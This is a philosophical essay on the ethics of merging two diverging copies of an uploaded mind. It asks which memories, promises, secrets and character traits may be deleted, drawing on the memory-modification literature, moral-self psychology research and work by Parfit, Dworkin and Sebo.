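Erler thinks truthfulness matters but often isn't decisive, and he illustrates this with a case from Walter Glannon. A young scientist gives a disastrous talk at a conference. In Erler's version, the memory will drive him to do important work if he keeps it, but if he erases it, he will achieve less and suffer much less. Keeping it would be admirable, but it would be harsh to say that he must. Erler calls erasing it "permissibly suboptimal". But this memory largely concerns only the scientist. If he had falsified results that other researchers were relying on, wanting to suffer less would not be enough to justify erasing his memory of it.

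Blunting a memory may be objectionable even when it creates no false beliefs. *Memory-Modulation*, a 2018 paper, retells Erler's story of Elisabeth and Sonya, who were both bullied at school. When their old classmates invite them to parties years later, Sonya goes happily, while Elisabeth wants an apology first. Elisabeth wishes she were more like Sonya, so she takes propranolol. She still remembers what happened, but without pain or resentment, and she treats the bullies as if she had forgiven them. In *Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?*, Erler argues that she has lost something even though she knows all the facts, because her resentment was a reasonable response to what they did and was characteristic of her.

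This argument assumes that there is a real Elisabeth for her to be true to. According to *Erasing traumatic memories*, a 2015 paper, authenticity presupposes a fairly stable core of the self, which research in cognitive science has called into question. Leuenberger (2022) argues in *Memory Modification and Authenticity* that the effect on authenticity depends on which memories someone changes and how. The copies probably agree about grief, even though the merged Ines would have two recent characters to be true to. The original was fond of the friend, so B too would presumably grieve if told of the death.

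### What a merge changes

When someone erases a memory in ordinary life, other people usually still remember what happened. Joel's neighbours could tell him about Clementine. Trakas's overview of the field, *Ethics and Memory*, includes such conflicts with other people's memories among the practical problems with erasure. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, regards other people's part in a life as morally important, and argues that someone who changes her memories without considering it may become unable to build and maintain her own identity. The merged Ines might work out an account of the last 100 days that satisfied her, and then meet the partner, whose memories could contradict it.

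Erasing a memory is also less serious when other people remember the same events, because the truth is still available. But when copies merge, only one of them has any given memory from the 100 days apart. A may have been the only other person in the room when her friend talked about her childhood, and B may be the only person who knows which of the firm's accounts are false. These are also the memories somebody is most likely to want to delete, and once they are gone from the merged mind, nobody will have them.

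However, since these memories don't contradict each other, the engineers don't have to delete any of them on the day of the merge. The Council also argues that a drug to dull a memory as it forms has to be taken soon after the event, before anyone can tell whether the memory will be crippling or whether the person will eventually come to terms with it. But Ines could keep A's memory of the bedside for a year and delete it then if she still couldn't bear it. A secret is the exception, because B's side of the merged mind will know it from the first morning unless it is deleted before then.

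Keeping and erasing are also not the only choices. Here is what four possible treatments of the fraud would mean:

| Treatment | What the merged Ines knows | What she is likely to feel | What the partner can learn from her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Archive it and leave her a note | That a record exists, and whom it concerns | Unease | Everything, if she opens the record |
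| Delete the scene and keep the fact | That B cheated him, and of how much | Some guilt, as about something she has read | The amount, but few details |
| Soften it | Everything | Not much | Everything, from someone who doesn't seem sorry |

An archive would preserve the evidence and allow Ines to change her mind. The simplest kind is an account that B dictates before the merge. A recording of the connections in B's brain would preserve more, but probably nobody could read a memory from it except by running B. A saved state of B is therefore much more than a record, because if the partner's lawyers wanted a witness in ten years, they could start her up again, alone, to answer for something that from her point of view had just happened. It would be wrong to do this to her merely because it was more convenient than taking a statement earlier.

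The note matters as much as the record, because if Ines doesn't know the record exists, she is no better informed than if the engineers had erased everything. With a note, she knows there is a gap and roughly where it is, so she won't confidently deny what B did. She would also be curious and might open the record within a week, in which case the memory was probably not one she could live without.

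Softening a memory keeps its facts available, though perhaps not all of them. The Council describes an experiment in which Larry Cahill's team showed people slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, people normally remembered far more of the tragic story. Those who had taken propranolol an hour before the slides found the tragic story just as sad at the time, but later remembered it no better than the dull one. The feeling had apparently fixed the details in memory. A's memories have already formed, so she might not lose details in this way, but memories also fade when they aren't recalled, and she may recall the bedside less often if it no longer moves her.

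### Whether the merged mind must keep A's promise

Sotala and Valpola leave open whether earlier contracts bind a merged mind. There is good reason to think they do, since normally only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. A couldn't release herself from her promise to look after the sister, and it would be strange if she could get out of it by merging with somebody who had promised nothing. If that worked, Ines could send out a copy to borrow money, merge with her, and keep the money without the debt.

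B might object that she never promised anything and would spend much of her future keeping someone else's word. The usual rule for company mergers suggests an answer. The resulting company takes over the debts of both companies along with their assets, because the creditors had no say in the merger. The sister had no say in this one either. B does have a legitimate complaint if A hid the promise until B had agreed to merge. But that complaint is against A, and the two no longer exist separately after the merge, so B cannot take it up with her. Each copy should therefore tell the other about her commitments before either agrees to merge.

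A harder objection is that the merged Ines may be a new person, in which case she is more like A's heir. People expect an heir to pay the dead person's debts out of the estate, but not to spend years nursing someone because his aunt once said she would. Even on this view, the merged Ines has inherited A's affection for the sister and A's knowledge of what the friend was afraid of, and the sister has been counting on her. These would be reasons to help even if she had never heard of the promise.

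Sotala and Valpola also ask what happens if a merged mind signs a contract and then splits again. The sister's case suggests that each new copy would owe her the care, but that if one looks after her properly, the other no longer has to, just as a creditor can't collect the same debt twice from two people who borrowed together.

If the engineers delete the merged Ines's memory of the promise, she will still be bound by it, and she will break it without knowing. People often excuse forgetting on the grounds that nobody can help it. According to Trakas, Christoph Bublitz and Martin Dresler argue for this reason that people aren't responsible for what they forget, while others think that memory is partly under our control. Neither view excuses the deletion, because somebody ordered it and the engineers carried it out on purpose.

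The engineers could delete A's memory of the evening she made the promise but leave the knowledge that she made it. The merged Ines could then keep her word, as people do when they rely on a note they wrote to themselves. But she might not keep it very well, because "Look after my sister" leaves almost everything to judgment, and A's judgment came partly from that evening. Trakas reports that Avishai Margalit and Jeffrey Blustein think remembering is sometimes valuable in itself, because it expresses care for people close to us. If so, the bedside memory might be part of what A owes her friend, and a note wouldn't fully replace it.

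B's contract with the firm is also binding. If the merged Ines doesn't have time for both commitments, she could pay for a carer or buy her way out of the contract. Either choice will disappoint someone, who will deserve an explanation. Deleting her memory of one commitment would only prevent her from giving that explanation.

### Whether deleting the secret protects the friend

Suppose the friend told A that she had once had a child and given him up for adoption, and asked her never to repeat it. Sotala and Valpola list other people's secrets among the barriers to merging, but a merge doesn't obviously betray this one. The number of minds that know about the child is the same before and after the merge, so if the friend only wanted as few people as possible to know, she has lost nothing.

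The friend may have cared more about what sort of person knew her secret. She chose somebody patient and loyal, and the merged Ines will also be somebody who recently lied to a colleague for money. Sotala and Valpola make a related point about state secrets. Before sharing one, a person has to consider whether the listener will be careless with it or might be captured by an enemy. Uploads are especially exposed, because an enemy might extract everything a captured mind knows. Deletion would protect the friend against both dangers, and it would be easy to justify if she had asked for it. The right to be forgotten began as a legal right to have private information removed from search engines, but Trakas mentions that the philosopher Basu treats it as part of what people morally owe each other. On that view, a friend might reasonably ask A to forget what she had said as well as to keep quiet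 about it.

But deletion can also expose a secret. The engineers have to find the memory before they can remove it, and if they find it by reading it, more people will know about the child than if they had left the memory alone. A would need a way to mark the memory herself without revealing its contents. The merged Ines also couldn't guard a secret she didn't know. If A found a photograph of the friend holding a baby, she would put it away, but the merged Ines might show it to the sister and ask who the baby was.

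The secret may also matter to the son, who might one day ask whether heart disease runs in the family. A would have to choose between her promise of silence and his health, and many people would think that she should tell him. If the memory were deleted, the merged Ines would be unable to tell him. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu take seriously the value of one person's memories as evidence for others, and suggest a duty to keep such memories unless they are very traumatic. This secret isn't traumatic for A, so she would need some other reason to delete it. A sealed record, which someone could open only if the son asked, might satisfy everyone. It would break the letter of the promise less than telling him now, though the friend, whom nobody can ask, might have disliked even that.

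### Whether deleting the fraud removes B's guilt

Deleting the memory of a wrong stops a person from feeling guilty, but they are still guilty and can no longer answer for what they did. The Council discusses Lady Macbeth, who helped to murder a king and cannot stop reliving it. It observes that if a doctor could cure her of the memory, she would still be a murderess, but she would no longer have a conscience about it. Similarly, B took the money, and deleting the memory from the merged Ines would not change that. She would stop feeling guilty, but she would be unable to explain what happened or apologise for it.

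The partner has a claim to repayment on any theory of who the merged Ines is, because she would still have the money. Someone who inherits a stolen painting has done nothing wrong, but she has to give it back. Ines might say that she isn't B and so was never guilty, and philosophers who disagree about survival will disagree about this too. She would still owe the partner the money, and the memory would let her find out how much.

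The partner may want more than repayment, such as to know whether B planned it from the beginning and whether she lied to him about other things. According to Trakas, Margalit thinks that forgetting a wrong makes forgiveness impossible, while Paul Ricoeur and Blustein think that forgiving means keeping the memory but giving it less weight in the present. They are writing mainly about the forgiver's memory, and the partner will still remember what he knows. But if B's memory is gone, he would have to forgive a woman who couldn't tell him what she was sorry for, which he might manage but would probably find rather pointless.

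Erler considers a defence that the merged Ines could try. In Erler's example, Susan is terrified of public speaking but hides it with medication, so her audience assumes that she is naturally confident. She hasn't lied to anyone, and she isn't obliged to correct them. Likewise, somebody who erases a memory only to feel better may foresee that this will mislead people about her past, without intending it to. But Erler restricts the defence to cases where nobody asks directly, and the partner is certain to ask. The merged Ines would sincerely deny the fraud, which would make her more convincing than an ordinary liar and do him more harm.

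Deletion could be good for B's future victims. Erler quotes Liao and Sandberg's remark that remembering a crime may make it easier to commit another, since the person has already done it once. The Council feared the opposite, that a criminal who could numb her memory after one crime would be readier to commit the next. Neither side offers evidence, and both effects might be real. The Council's fear seems more pressing in B's case, because if the merged Ines keeps B's boldness but has no memory of where it led, she has the trait that made the fraud easier and no particular reason to be wary of it.

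A has an interest here as well. It seems unfair that A, who cheated nobody, will remember cheating B's partner as if she had done it herself after the merge (if she survives it). A provenance label would help, but it could also become an excuse, since the merged person could truthfully say "That was B" and enjoy B's money without thinking about B's partner. If A finds the prospect of having this memory unbearable, she can refuse to merge until B has confessed to her partner and paid him back.

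### Which considerations weigh most

The strongest reasons against deleting a memory are the claims other people have on it. A and B can waive their own interests, but not the sister's claim to be looked after or the partner's claim to be repaid. Kolber, like Liao and Sandberg, is among the strongest defenders of people's freedom to change their memories, yet all three allow for limits of this kind.

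Nearly everyone in the debate, including the Council, would allow a person to soften a memory that caused suffering severe enough to ruin her life, even if what she remembered became less true. Suffering might sometimes outweigh other people's claims too. Trakas notes that Liao and Sandberg think a duty to testify could be too heavy a burden for some victims. But in a merge, relieving suffering rarely has to conflict with those claims. If B dictates a full account and the merged Ines knows that it exists, the partner can have most of what he needs, and she can have the memory softened. Suffering justifies erasure only when such milder treatments have failed.

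Ines's own interest in knowing the main facts of her life ranks below these. This interest matters, but Erler is right that she may sacrifice some of it for a more comfortable life, as long as any harm falls mostly on her. Her interest in feeling what the facts warrant is probably weaker still, because reasonable people respond to the same events so differently. A mere wish not to be bothered by a memory comes last, but it is enough to justify a deletion when nothing else is at stake.

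Trivial memories, such as B's dull afternoons at the office, can usually be discarded. Forgetting even has some advantage. The Council mentions the memory patient Shereshevskii, whose nearly perfect recall made normal relationships impossible for him. But people often can't tell what is trivial until later, and an afternoon spent filing invoices may turn out to be evidence. Casey also argues that a self is partly made by the way one memory leads to another. In his example from Spinoza, hoofprints in the sand make a soldier think of war but lead a countryman's thoughts somewhere else. Removing enough small memories could change these associations even if each memory was worthless. Since storage is cheap, the engineers should archive the afternoons anyway.

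A's grief should mostly stay. It is a fitting response to her friend's death, and the Council points out that having lost someone helps a person sympathise with others who have, as the sister has lost the same woman. Ines may have the grief softened if it is still disabling after a year, or earlier if it prevents her from looking after the sister at all. Erasing the memory of the bedside would be hard to justify, because A made the promise there and learned much of what she knows about keeping it.

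Whether A may delete the secret depends on whom it concerns. If it affects only the friend, and A can mark it without anyone reading it, A may delete it before the merge, and the friend might have wanted that. If it could matter to her son, A should keep it or seal it.

The merged Ines has to keep B's memory of the fraud at least until the partner has heard the truth and got his money back. After that, his claim on the memory is much weaker, and she could have it softened if the guilt is still tormenting her. She should still know that the fraud happened, because he may have more questions and because her next business partner would want her to know.

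## When it is permissible to discard character traits and values

If the merged Ines loses her memory of the fraud, someone can tell her about the fraud, and she can judge whether she should have kept the memory. Losing a trait is different, because she judges with her traits and values. Suppose the engineers remove A's patience and ask Ines a month later whether she misses it. She says no, because she gets more done and can't see why anyone would listen to the same story five times. If they had kept it, she would probably have said she was glad to have it. Both versions of her are satisfied, so asking her afterwards doesn't show which version is better.

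Asking beforehand has a similar problem. B's distrust affects how she judges a proposal to remove it, since she will wonder what the engineers stand to gain. A's trust makes her more willing to agree to things, including bad ones.

The problem is worse for some traits than for others. A taste for coffee barely affects how Ines judges anything else, so she could lose it and still assess the loss fairly. Without her patience, she might still be kind enough to notice that she was hurting the sister. The problem is worst for traits such as conscience and compassion, which she would need in order to judge almost any other change in herself.

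### Which changes people think alter a person

Psychologists have asked people which changes would make somebody a different person, and changes to moral traits usually matter most. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Some read that he was unchanged afterwards, and others that he had lost one thing. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if he was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, people on average only mildly disagreed that a man without a conscience was still Jim.

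Another 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait and rated how much each pill would change a person. A further 79 imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition | Not tested | 38% |
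| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Scores for individual memories differed widely from the averages. Removing memories of commuting scored 22%, but removing traumatic memories scored 66%, slightly more than removing empathy for other people's suffering (64%). Strohminger and Nichols think that memories matter to people mainly because of their connection with relationships. If so, most people would regard A's memory of the bedside as much more a part of A than B's memory of an afternoon of filing is a part of B.

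The two remaining studies used stories about souls and reincarnation, with similar results. For example, 118 people chose which trait in each pair was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty 89% of the time and creativity, the most popular non-moral trait, 47% of the time.

Imaginary pills are weak evidence of how people react to real changes. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients, mostly spouses or partners. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, inappropriate and less empathetic, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and changes in character, and answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. They also rated, on a five-point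 scale, whether the patient was still the same person underneath. The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three groups were about equally impaired in daily life.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. People who reported one standard deviation more moral change also reported 0.73 standard deviations more change in who the patient was. Language problems had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was the only significant predictor, but the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, and a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 114.

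These judgments also come from observers. Strohminger and Nichols suggested in 2014 that someone who lost all memory of her past might feel the loss much more keenly than her friends did. The survey is therefore better evidence of whether the sister would recognise the merged Ines than of whether B would recognise herself.

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report replicating the 2014 work. Starmans and Bloom (2018), however, argue in *Nothing Personal* that many such experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. A man whose character collapses is very unlike his former self, but his wife is still married to him. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *One but not the same*, add that "same person" has several ordinary uses. People say that a friend is a different person since his divorce without thinking that the old friend has ceased to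 exist. De Freitas and colleagues (2018), replying to Starmans and Bloom, maintain that the simplest interpretation of these findings is that people really do believe moral goodness defines a person.

The direction of the change also seems to matter. Kevin Tobia used the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed for the worse in 1848 after an iron rod went through his skull. According to LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, people who read a version in which Gage improved were more inclined to see him as the same person than people who read the usual version. Joshua Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* starts from the puzzle that the man after the accident is in one sense obviously Phineas, and compares the case with concepts that have two sets of criteria. For example, somebody who runs experiments for a salary but doesn't care about the truth is a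 scientist in one sense but not in another. A cruel Ines might likewise be Ines in only one sense.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two earlier experiments, using a sample of 803 Americans. Participants thought moral improvement reflected a person's true self more than moral decline did. They also saw more of the true self in changes that agreed with their own political views. An engineer who says distrust isn't part of the real Ines may therefore be describing his own values more than hers.

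These results don't settle which changes are permissible. People may be wrong about identity, and even if they are right, a large change can be a good one. Participants thought that a pill to remove psychopathy would change a person by 74%, but hardly anyone would advise a psychopath to refuse it for that reason. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people care so much about moral traits because these traits predict how someone will behave as a friend or partner. If so, the ratings can help predict who will be upset by a deletion, but they are much less useful for deciding whether Ines may choose it.

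### Removing a desire that its owner rejects

In the pill study, people thought that losing a craving for cigarettes (39%) and losing the desire to quit (36%) would change a smoker about equally. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to treat them very differently when he pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants his desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on. Removing either desire would end the conflict, but removing the craving would let him live as he wants to, whereas removing the desire to stay clean would leave him acting on the craving.

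Suppose B has started checking the office locks thirty times a night and hates doing it. On Frankfurt's view, there is a good case for removing the compulsion, and A would presumably be happy not to inherit it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively lists benefits of being able to modify minds, including breaking unwanted habits and addictions, developing greater virtues, and withstanding adversity better.

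Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that desires about desires are only more desires, so it isn't clear why they should have special authority. B might approve of her own distrust only because she is distrustful. Asking what she would endorse after calm reflection with all the facts would rule out some hasty choices, but her answer would still depend on her values.

People who delete the traits that conflict with the values they endorse can go badly wrong, as an example from Mark Twain that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in 1974 shows. Huckleberry Finn has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is a kind of theft, and he is ashamed that he can't bring himself to turn in his friend Jim. If he could have deleted the sympathy that stopped him, he would have acted on the values he endorsed and done a terrible thing by turning Jim in.

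A feeling that somebody disowns may be the only thing that stops her from making a serious mistake, so Ines has a reason to put up with some inner conflict. Suppose A now thinks that caring for people matters more than success, and B thinks the opposite. Some philosophers would say that one of them may have discovered something about what matters, and others that they have only come to prefer different lives. If there is anything to discover, each view is a check on the other, and Ines would lose that check if the engineers deleted one view or blended the two. She can also live with both views more easily than with two contradictory beliefs about a date, because people often weigh care and ambition differently from one week to the next.

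Some conflicts are not useful in this way. B still wants to check the lock just after seeing that it is locked, so she learns nothing about the door from the urge. Huck's sympathy for Jim, by contrast, was a response to how Jim had treated him. Before removing an unwanted desire, the engineers should therefore find out whether it changes when the facts change.

### Choosing for someone with different values

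L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty even for people who have reflected carefully. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. The usual advice for a big decision is to imagine each outcome, estimate how good it would be, and choose the best. Somebody who has never been a vampire can't imagine it well enough to do this, and vampires who recommend it are relying on tastes they acquired by becoming vampires.

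Losing a trait can raise the same difficulty. Suppose A would spend her life mainly on caring for people if she kept her patience, and mainly on business if she lost it. She would also value the two lives differently (the numbers are invented):

| | Life of caring | Life of business |
|---|---|---|
| By A's present standards | 8 | 3 |
| By her standards after losing her patience | 2 | 9 |

Deleting her patience is a loss of 5 by her present standards and a gain of 7 by her later ones. She can't conclude that she gains 2 overall, because the two sets of standards may not share a unit. And if she gave both sets equal weight, she could justify almost any deletion by also making herself easier to please.

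Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may be a sensible way to decide whether to have a child, but it seems a poor reason to give up compassion, since other people would suffer much of the resulting harm.

A merge changes Paul's problem in two ways. First, A can't avoid being transformed by refusing every deletion, because B's 100 days will still affect what the merged Ines cares about. Sotala and Valpola warn that joining two minds might produce entirely new preferences that nobody could have predicted. Second, A can ask B what it is like to be bold and distrustful, and B is an unusually good source because she shares A's first 14,600 days. B will answer by her new standards, as the vampires do, but she can say what surprised her.

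### When nobody wants the old trait back

Bostrom and Shulman describe how this kind of choice can go permanently wrong. Somebody might change her motives without foreseeing a drawback, and then be unwilling to change back because the new motives are "self-protective".

Suppose B's firm persuades the merged Ines to give up her compassion for strangers, because it makes her slow to dismiss people. The engineers store everything they remove. A year later she has dismissed half the staff, and a friend suggests restoring the compassion. Ines expects that if she had it again, she would worry about the people she dismissed and probably send some of them money. By her present standards, these would only be drawbacks. The deletion is technically reversible, but she has no reason to reverse it, so she declines.

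Some losses are much less likely to become permanent in this way. If Ines lost her taste for music, she would remember how much she used to enjoy it, and since she would still like enjoying things, she might well want it back. Compassion is different because much of her reason for wanting it was the concern for other people that she has lost.

However, not wanting to reverse a change doesn't show that it was a mistake. Someone cured of cruelty doesn't want to be cruel again either. Bostrom and Shulman also list stable commitments and protecting people's ideals from momentary temptation among the benefits of the same technology. But if a change was a mistake, the person who made it may no longer be able to tell.

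They worry about pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family, especially pressure to become extremely loyal to a faction. B's firm, for example, would benefit if the merged Ines stopped taking days off to look after somebody's sister. They propose safeguards such as stricter standards for informed consent, limits on some kinds of modification, and letting an earlier saved state approve or veto a change. They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the desire to reverse them.

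This gives Ines a reason to leave her conscience and compassion alone at the merge, even if she is willing to experiment with other traits. The engineers could also suspend a trait for a month and have it return automatically, whether or not she wanted it back. She might object when the month was up, and somebody would then have to decide whether to listen to her.

### What Ines may discard

Before removing a trait, the engineers should ask whether it is a response to evidence, whether both copies reject it, and whether Ines could undo the change. Undoing it requires both a stored copy of the trait and some reason to want it back.

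Suppose B has come to enjoy humiliating junior staff. She may have learned something true, such as that a few of them work harder under a strict manager, and the merged Ines can keep that belief. But nothing B has learned about the staff justifies enjoying their humiliation. If B is ashamed of this enjoyment, both copies reject it, and removing it is much like removing the lock-checking. The original Ines's lack of cruelty adds little to the case for removal, since she also lacked A's patience.

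If B isn't ashamed of the cruelty, removing it means overriding her, which is harder to justify. The best argument for removing it is that the staff would suffer for as long as Ines kept it. She could try to become kinder by ordinary effort, and some people would admire her more for that, but the staff would keep suffering while she tried. She wouldn't want the cruelty back after the deletion, but that doesn't justify deleting it, because she might have been just as content to keep it.

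The engineers would need to describe the trait carefully. If they dislike how businesses work, they might mistake B's bluntness for cruelty and sincerely believe that they were uncovering the real Ines, as Lee and Feldman's participants might have done. Describing the trait as "enjoys humiliating people" rather than "is hard on people" would make this mistake less likely. Ines should also keep her memories of what she did, because she owes the staff an apology.

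B's distrust is more difficult, since some of it may be justified. Suppose a supplier took a large deposit from her in her second week and disappeared, and two other people at the firm then lied to her. It is possible to make a rough comparison between her distrust and her experience:

| | People she relied on | People who betrayed her | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, over 40 years | 200 | 10 | 5% |
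| A, over 100 days | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| B, over 100 days | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Merged Ines | 240 | 13 | 5.4% |

If B now expects half the people she meets to cheat her, her experience doesn't justify that expectation, and some of her distrust may come from her need to think badly of the partner she was cheating. But the overall rate of 5.4% could mislead Ines too, because A was dealing with nurses and neighbours, whose behaviour is little evidence of how suppliers behave. The merged Ines would be sensible to check suppliers more carefully than the original did, and deleting all of B's distrust would lose that lesson.

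The copies are also likely to disagree about which traits to discard. Copy A may think copy B has become bitter, while B thinks A is naive. Neither opinion can settle the question, because each depends partly on the trait being judged.

Leaving Ines with too much distrust is harder to correct than removing too much. If the engineers remove too much, she will find out when somebody cheats her, which may be expensive. If they leave too much, she may never find out, because she will avoid the people who would have treated her well. This favours erring towards trust when little money is at stake. But the merge itself may greatly reduce her distrust, since she will remember A's dealings with the 20 people who didn't let A down as if they were her own. It would be better to see how she treats people after the merge before deleting anything. If she is still alarmed by suppliers who have been honest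 with her for years, that part of her distrust has stopped responding to evidence, and she could reasonably have it removed.

A's patience is welcome, and the question is whether to keep it without the grief that gave A reasons to be patient. There is generally nothing wrong with having a trait whose origin one has lost. Some traits outlast even severe amnesia. A man may be patient because of a grandmother he barely remembers, and it would be strange to say he should give up his patience until he could explain it.

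But A's patience rests on understanding as well as habit. At the bedside she learned that her friend kept asking the same question because she was frightened, and that hurrying her made it worse. Without that understanding, the merged Ines might be equally patient with a supplier who had missed his fifth deadline. She might also stop being patient with the sister as soon as it became inconvenient, because she couldn't say why it mattered. If the engineers remove the grief, they should at least make sure she still knows where the patience came from and what it was for.

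*Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* (Chen, Urminsky and Bartels, 2016) proposes that people's views about what makes someone who she is depend on how they think her memories, moral qualities and personality traits cause one another. If so, somebody who thinks A's grief made her patient would probably see removing the grief as a greater change to her than somebody who thinks she just happened to become patient at the same time.

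The grief is a response to the friend's death, and the evidence for that hasn't changed. A doesn't reject the grief, although she might like it to hurt less. Whether she could undo its removal depends on how the engineers do it. If they ease the pain but leave her fondness for her friend, thinking about the death may bring some of the grief back. If they remove the fondness, she will react to the death as she would to a stranger's and see no reason to want to feel more. So even if the engineers ease the pain, they should keep the fondness, which is also one of A's reasons for being patient with the sister.

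## Who should decide what is deleted

A may want to keep her grief exactly as it is, and B, who will share it after the merge, may not want it. The engineers can tell them what each choice would probably do to the merged Ines, but knowing this doesn't give the engineers the right to choose.

Rules that require consent can leave open whose consent counts. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), language models debated and drafted 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. Thirty-five had rules about consent to modification, and some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone merged it with another, split it or returned it to an earlier state. None addressed whether consent given before an agent was rolled back, copied or rewritten would still bind whoever existed afterwards. This question rarely arises in human law, because the patient who agrees to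 an operation is normally the person who wakes up from it.

### Instructions from the original

The original Ines could leave instructions before the copying. She would be unusually impartial, because both copies will continue from her and she doesn't know which will sit at a bedside and which will run a firm.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit describes a case in which an earlier self tries to control a later one. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only by him, with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as only his later self.

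In middle age he does ask. Normally he could release her from her promise, as long as his judgment was sound. An addict begging for the cigarettes he told you to withhold can't release you, because addiction clouds his judgment. The husband's judgment is sound, but his wife may still feel that he can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and in her view he no longer exists. Parfit thinks her view is more plausible if survival consists of connections that come in degrees, although it doesn't strictly follow.

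Suppose the engineers promised the original Ines that they would preserve her trust in people. On the wife's reasoning, B can't release them from this promise if she has become a different self. But after 100 days B still has nearly all of the original's memories and most of her character, so the engineers would have little reason to treat her as a different self. After 20 years they would have more reason, but the original would then be giving orders to somebody she barely resembled, and it would be much less clear why that person should obey. Parfit notices a related asymmetry in promises. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but if I promise that all *my* later selves will help you, one could plausibly reply that I can bind only my present self. The cases also differ because the Russian was giving away land, whereas the original Ines would be deciding what another person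 may think and feel.

A dispute about dementia raises the same problem. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that, while still well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she became demented, and he argued that doctors should follow it. He thought people's views about what makes their lives good as a whole should outweigh the pleasures they can still enjoy after losing the ability to form such views. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to Margo as she is now, when she enjoys her life. People who sign such directives often can't foresee what their condition will be like, and Margo may have few psychological ties to the woman who signed.

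Neither side gives the original Ines much authority over A and B. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo being unable to make a new judgment about her life as a whole. A and B can make one, which replaces the old judgment as a new will replaces an earlier one. Dresser's point about foresight is even stronger here, since the original has never heard of the secret or the fraud. An instruction to keep whatever is kind in her wouldn't settle what the engineers should do with a shameful memory that somebody else needs.

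Instructions can also fail because the people or systems carrying them out change. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a paper on AI re-creations of dead people, mentions Michael Bommer, who authorised a re-creation of himself. How it would operate after his death depended on his spouse, a company and AI models, all of which could change.

The original is therefore better placed to decide how the merge should happen than what it should keep. She could require that both copies agree, that the engineers erase nothing in the first year, and that someone independent hold the saved states. These rules don't depend on what happens during the 100 days, and they are fairer because she doesn't know which copy would benefit.

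### A veto for each copy

A and B are both competent adults, so the simplest rule is that nothing is deleted unless both agree. Someone might object that they are both Ines, and that a person doesn't need her own permission to change herself.

In *The Just Soul*, Sebo argues that even one person can owe herself something like this. He asks you to imagine you are a poet who gets up early, and your friend Doug is a punk musician who drinks until dawn. A scientist puts you both into one body, which has your mind from six in the morning and Doug's from six in the evening. It would clearly be wrong for Doug to get his way by threatening to ruin your days. Next, the scientist lets each of you remember what the other does, and then gives you most of the same beliefs and desires. Finally, you start calling yourselves "my day self" and "my night self". By then you are much like an ordinary person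 who wants to drink at night and regrets it in the morning. Sebo thinks the duty to compromise still applies after every step, because the two selves still have different aims, depend on the same limited resources and can harm each other.

Many people will resist his last step, since nobody seems to wrong himself by pouring his beer down the sink. Sebo partly accommodates them, because he thinks the two selves' closeness gives them many more things to compromise about, and so a right to restrain each other much more often than friends may. But the argument about A and B doesn't need the last step. They live apart, want different things and are about to share one life, so they are more like the poet and the musician at the beginning of the story.

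The result depends on what each copy can veto. If A and B can each block the deletion of anything they had, B can insist on keeping her enjoyment of humiliating people. If each can instead block the addition of anything the other had, A will keep out B's fraud and B will keep out A's grief. They could continue until they had excluded both sets of 100 days and only the original was left. It seems better for them to negotiate a complete plan, which either can refuse.

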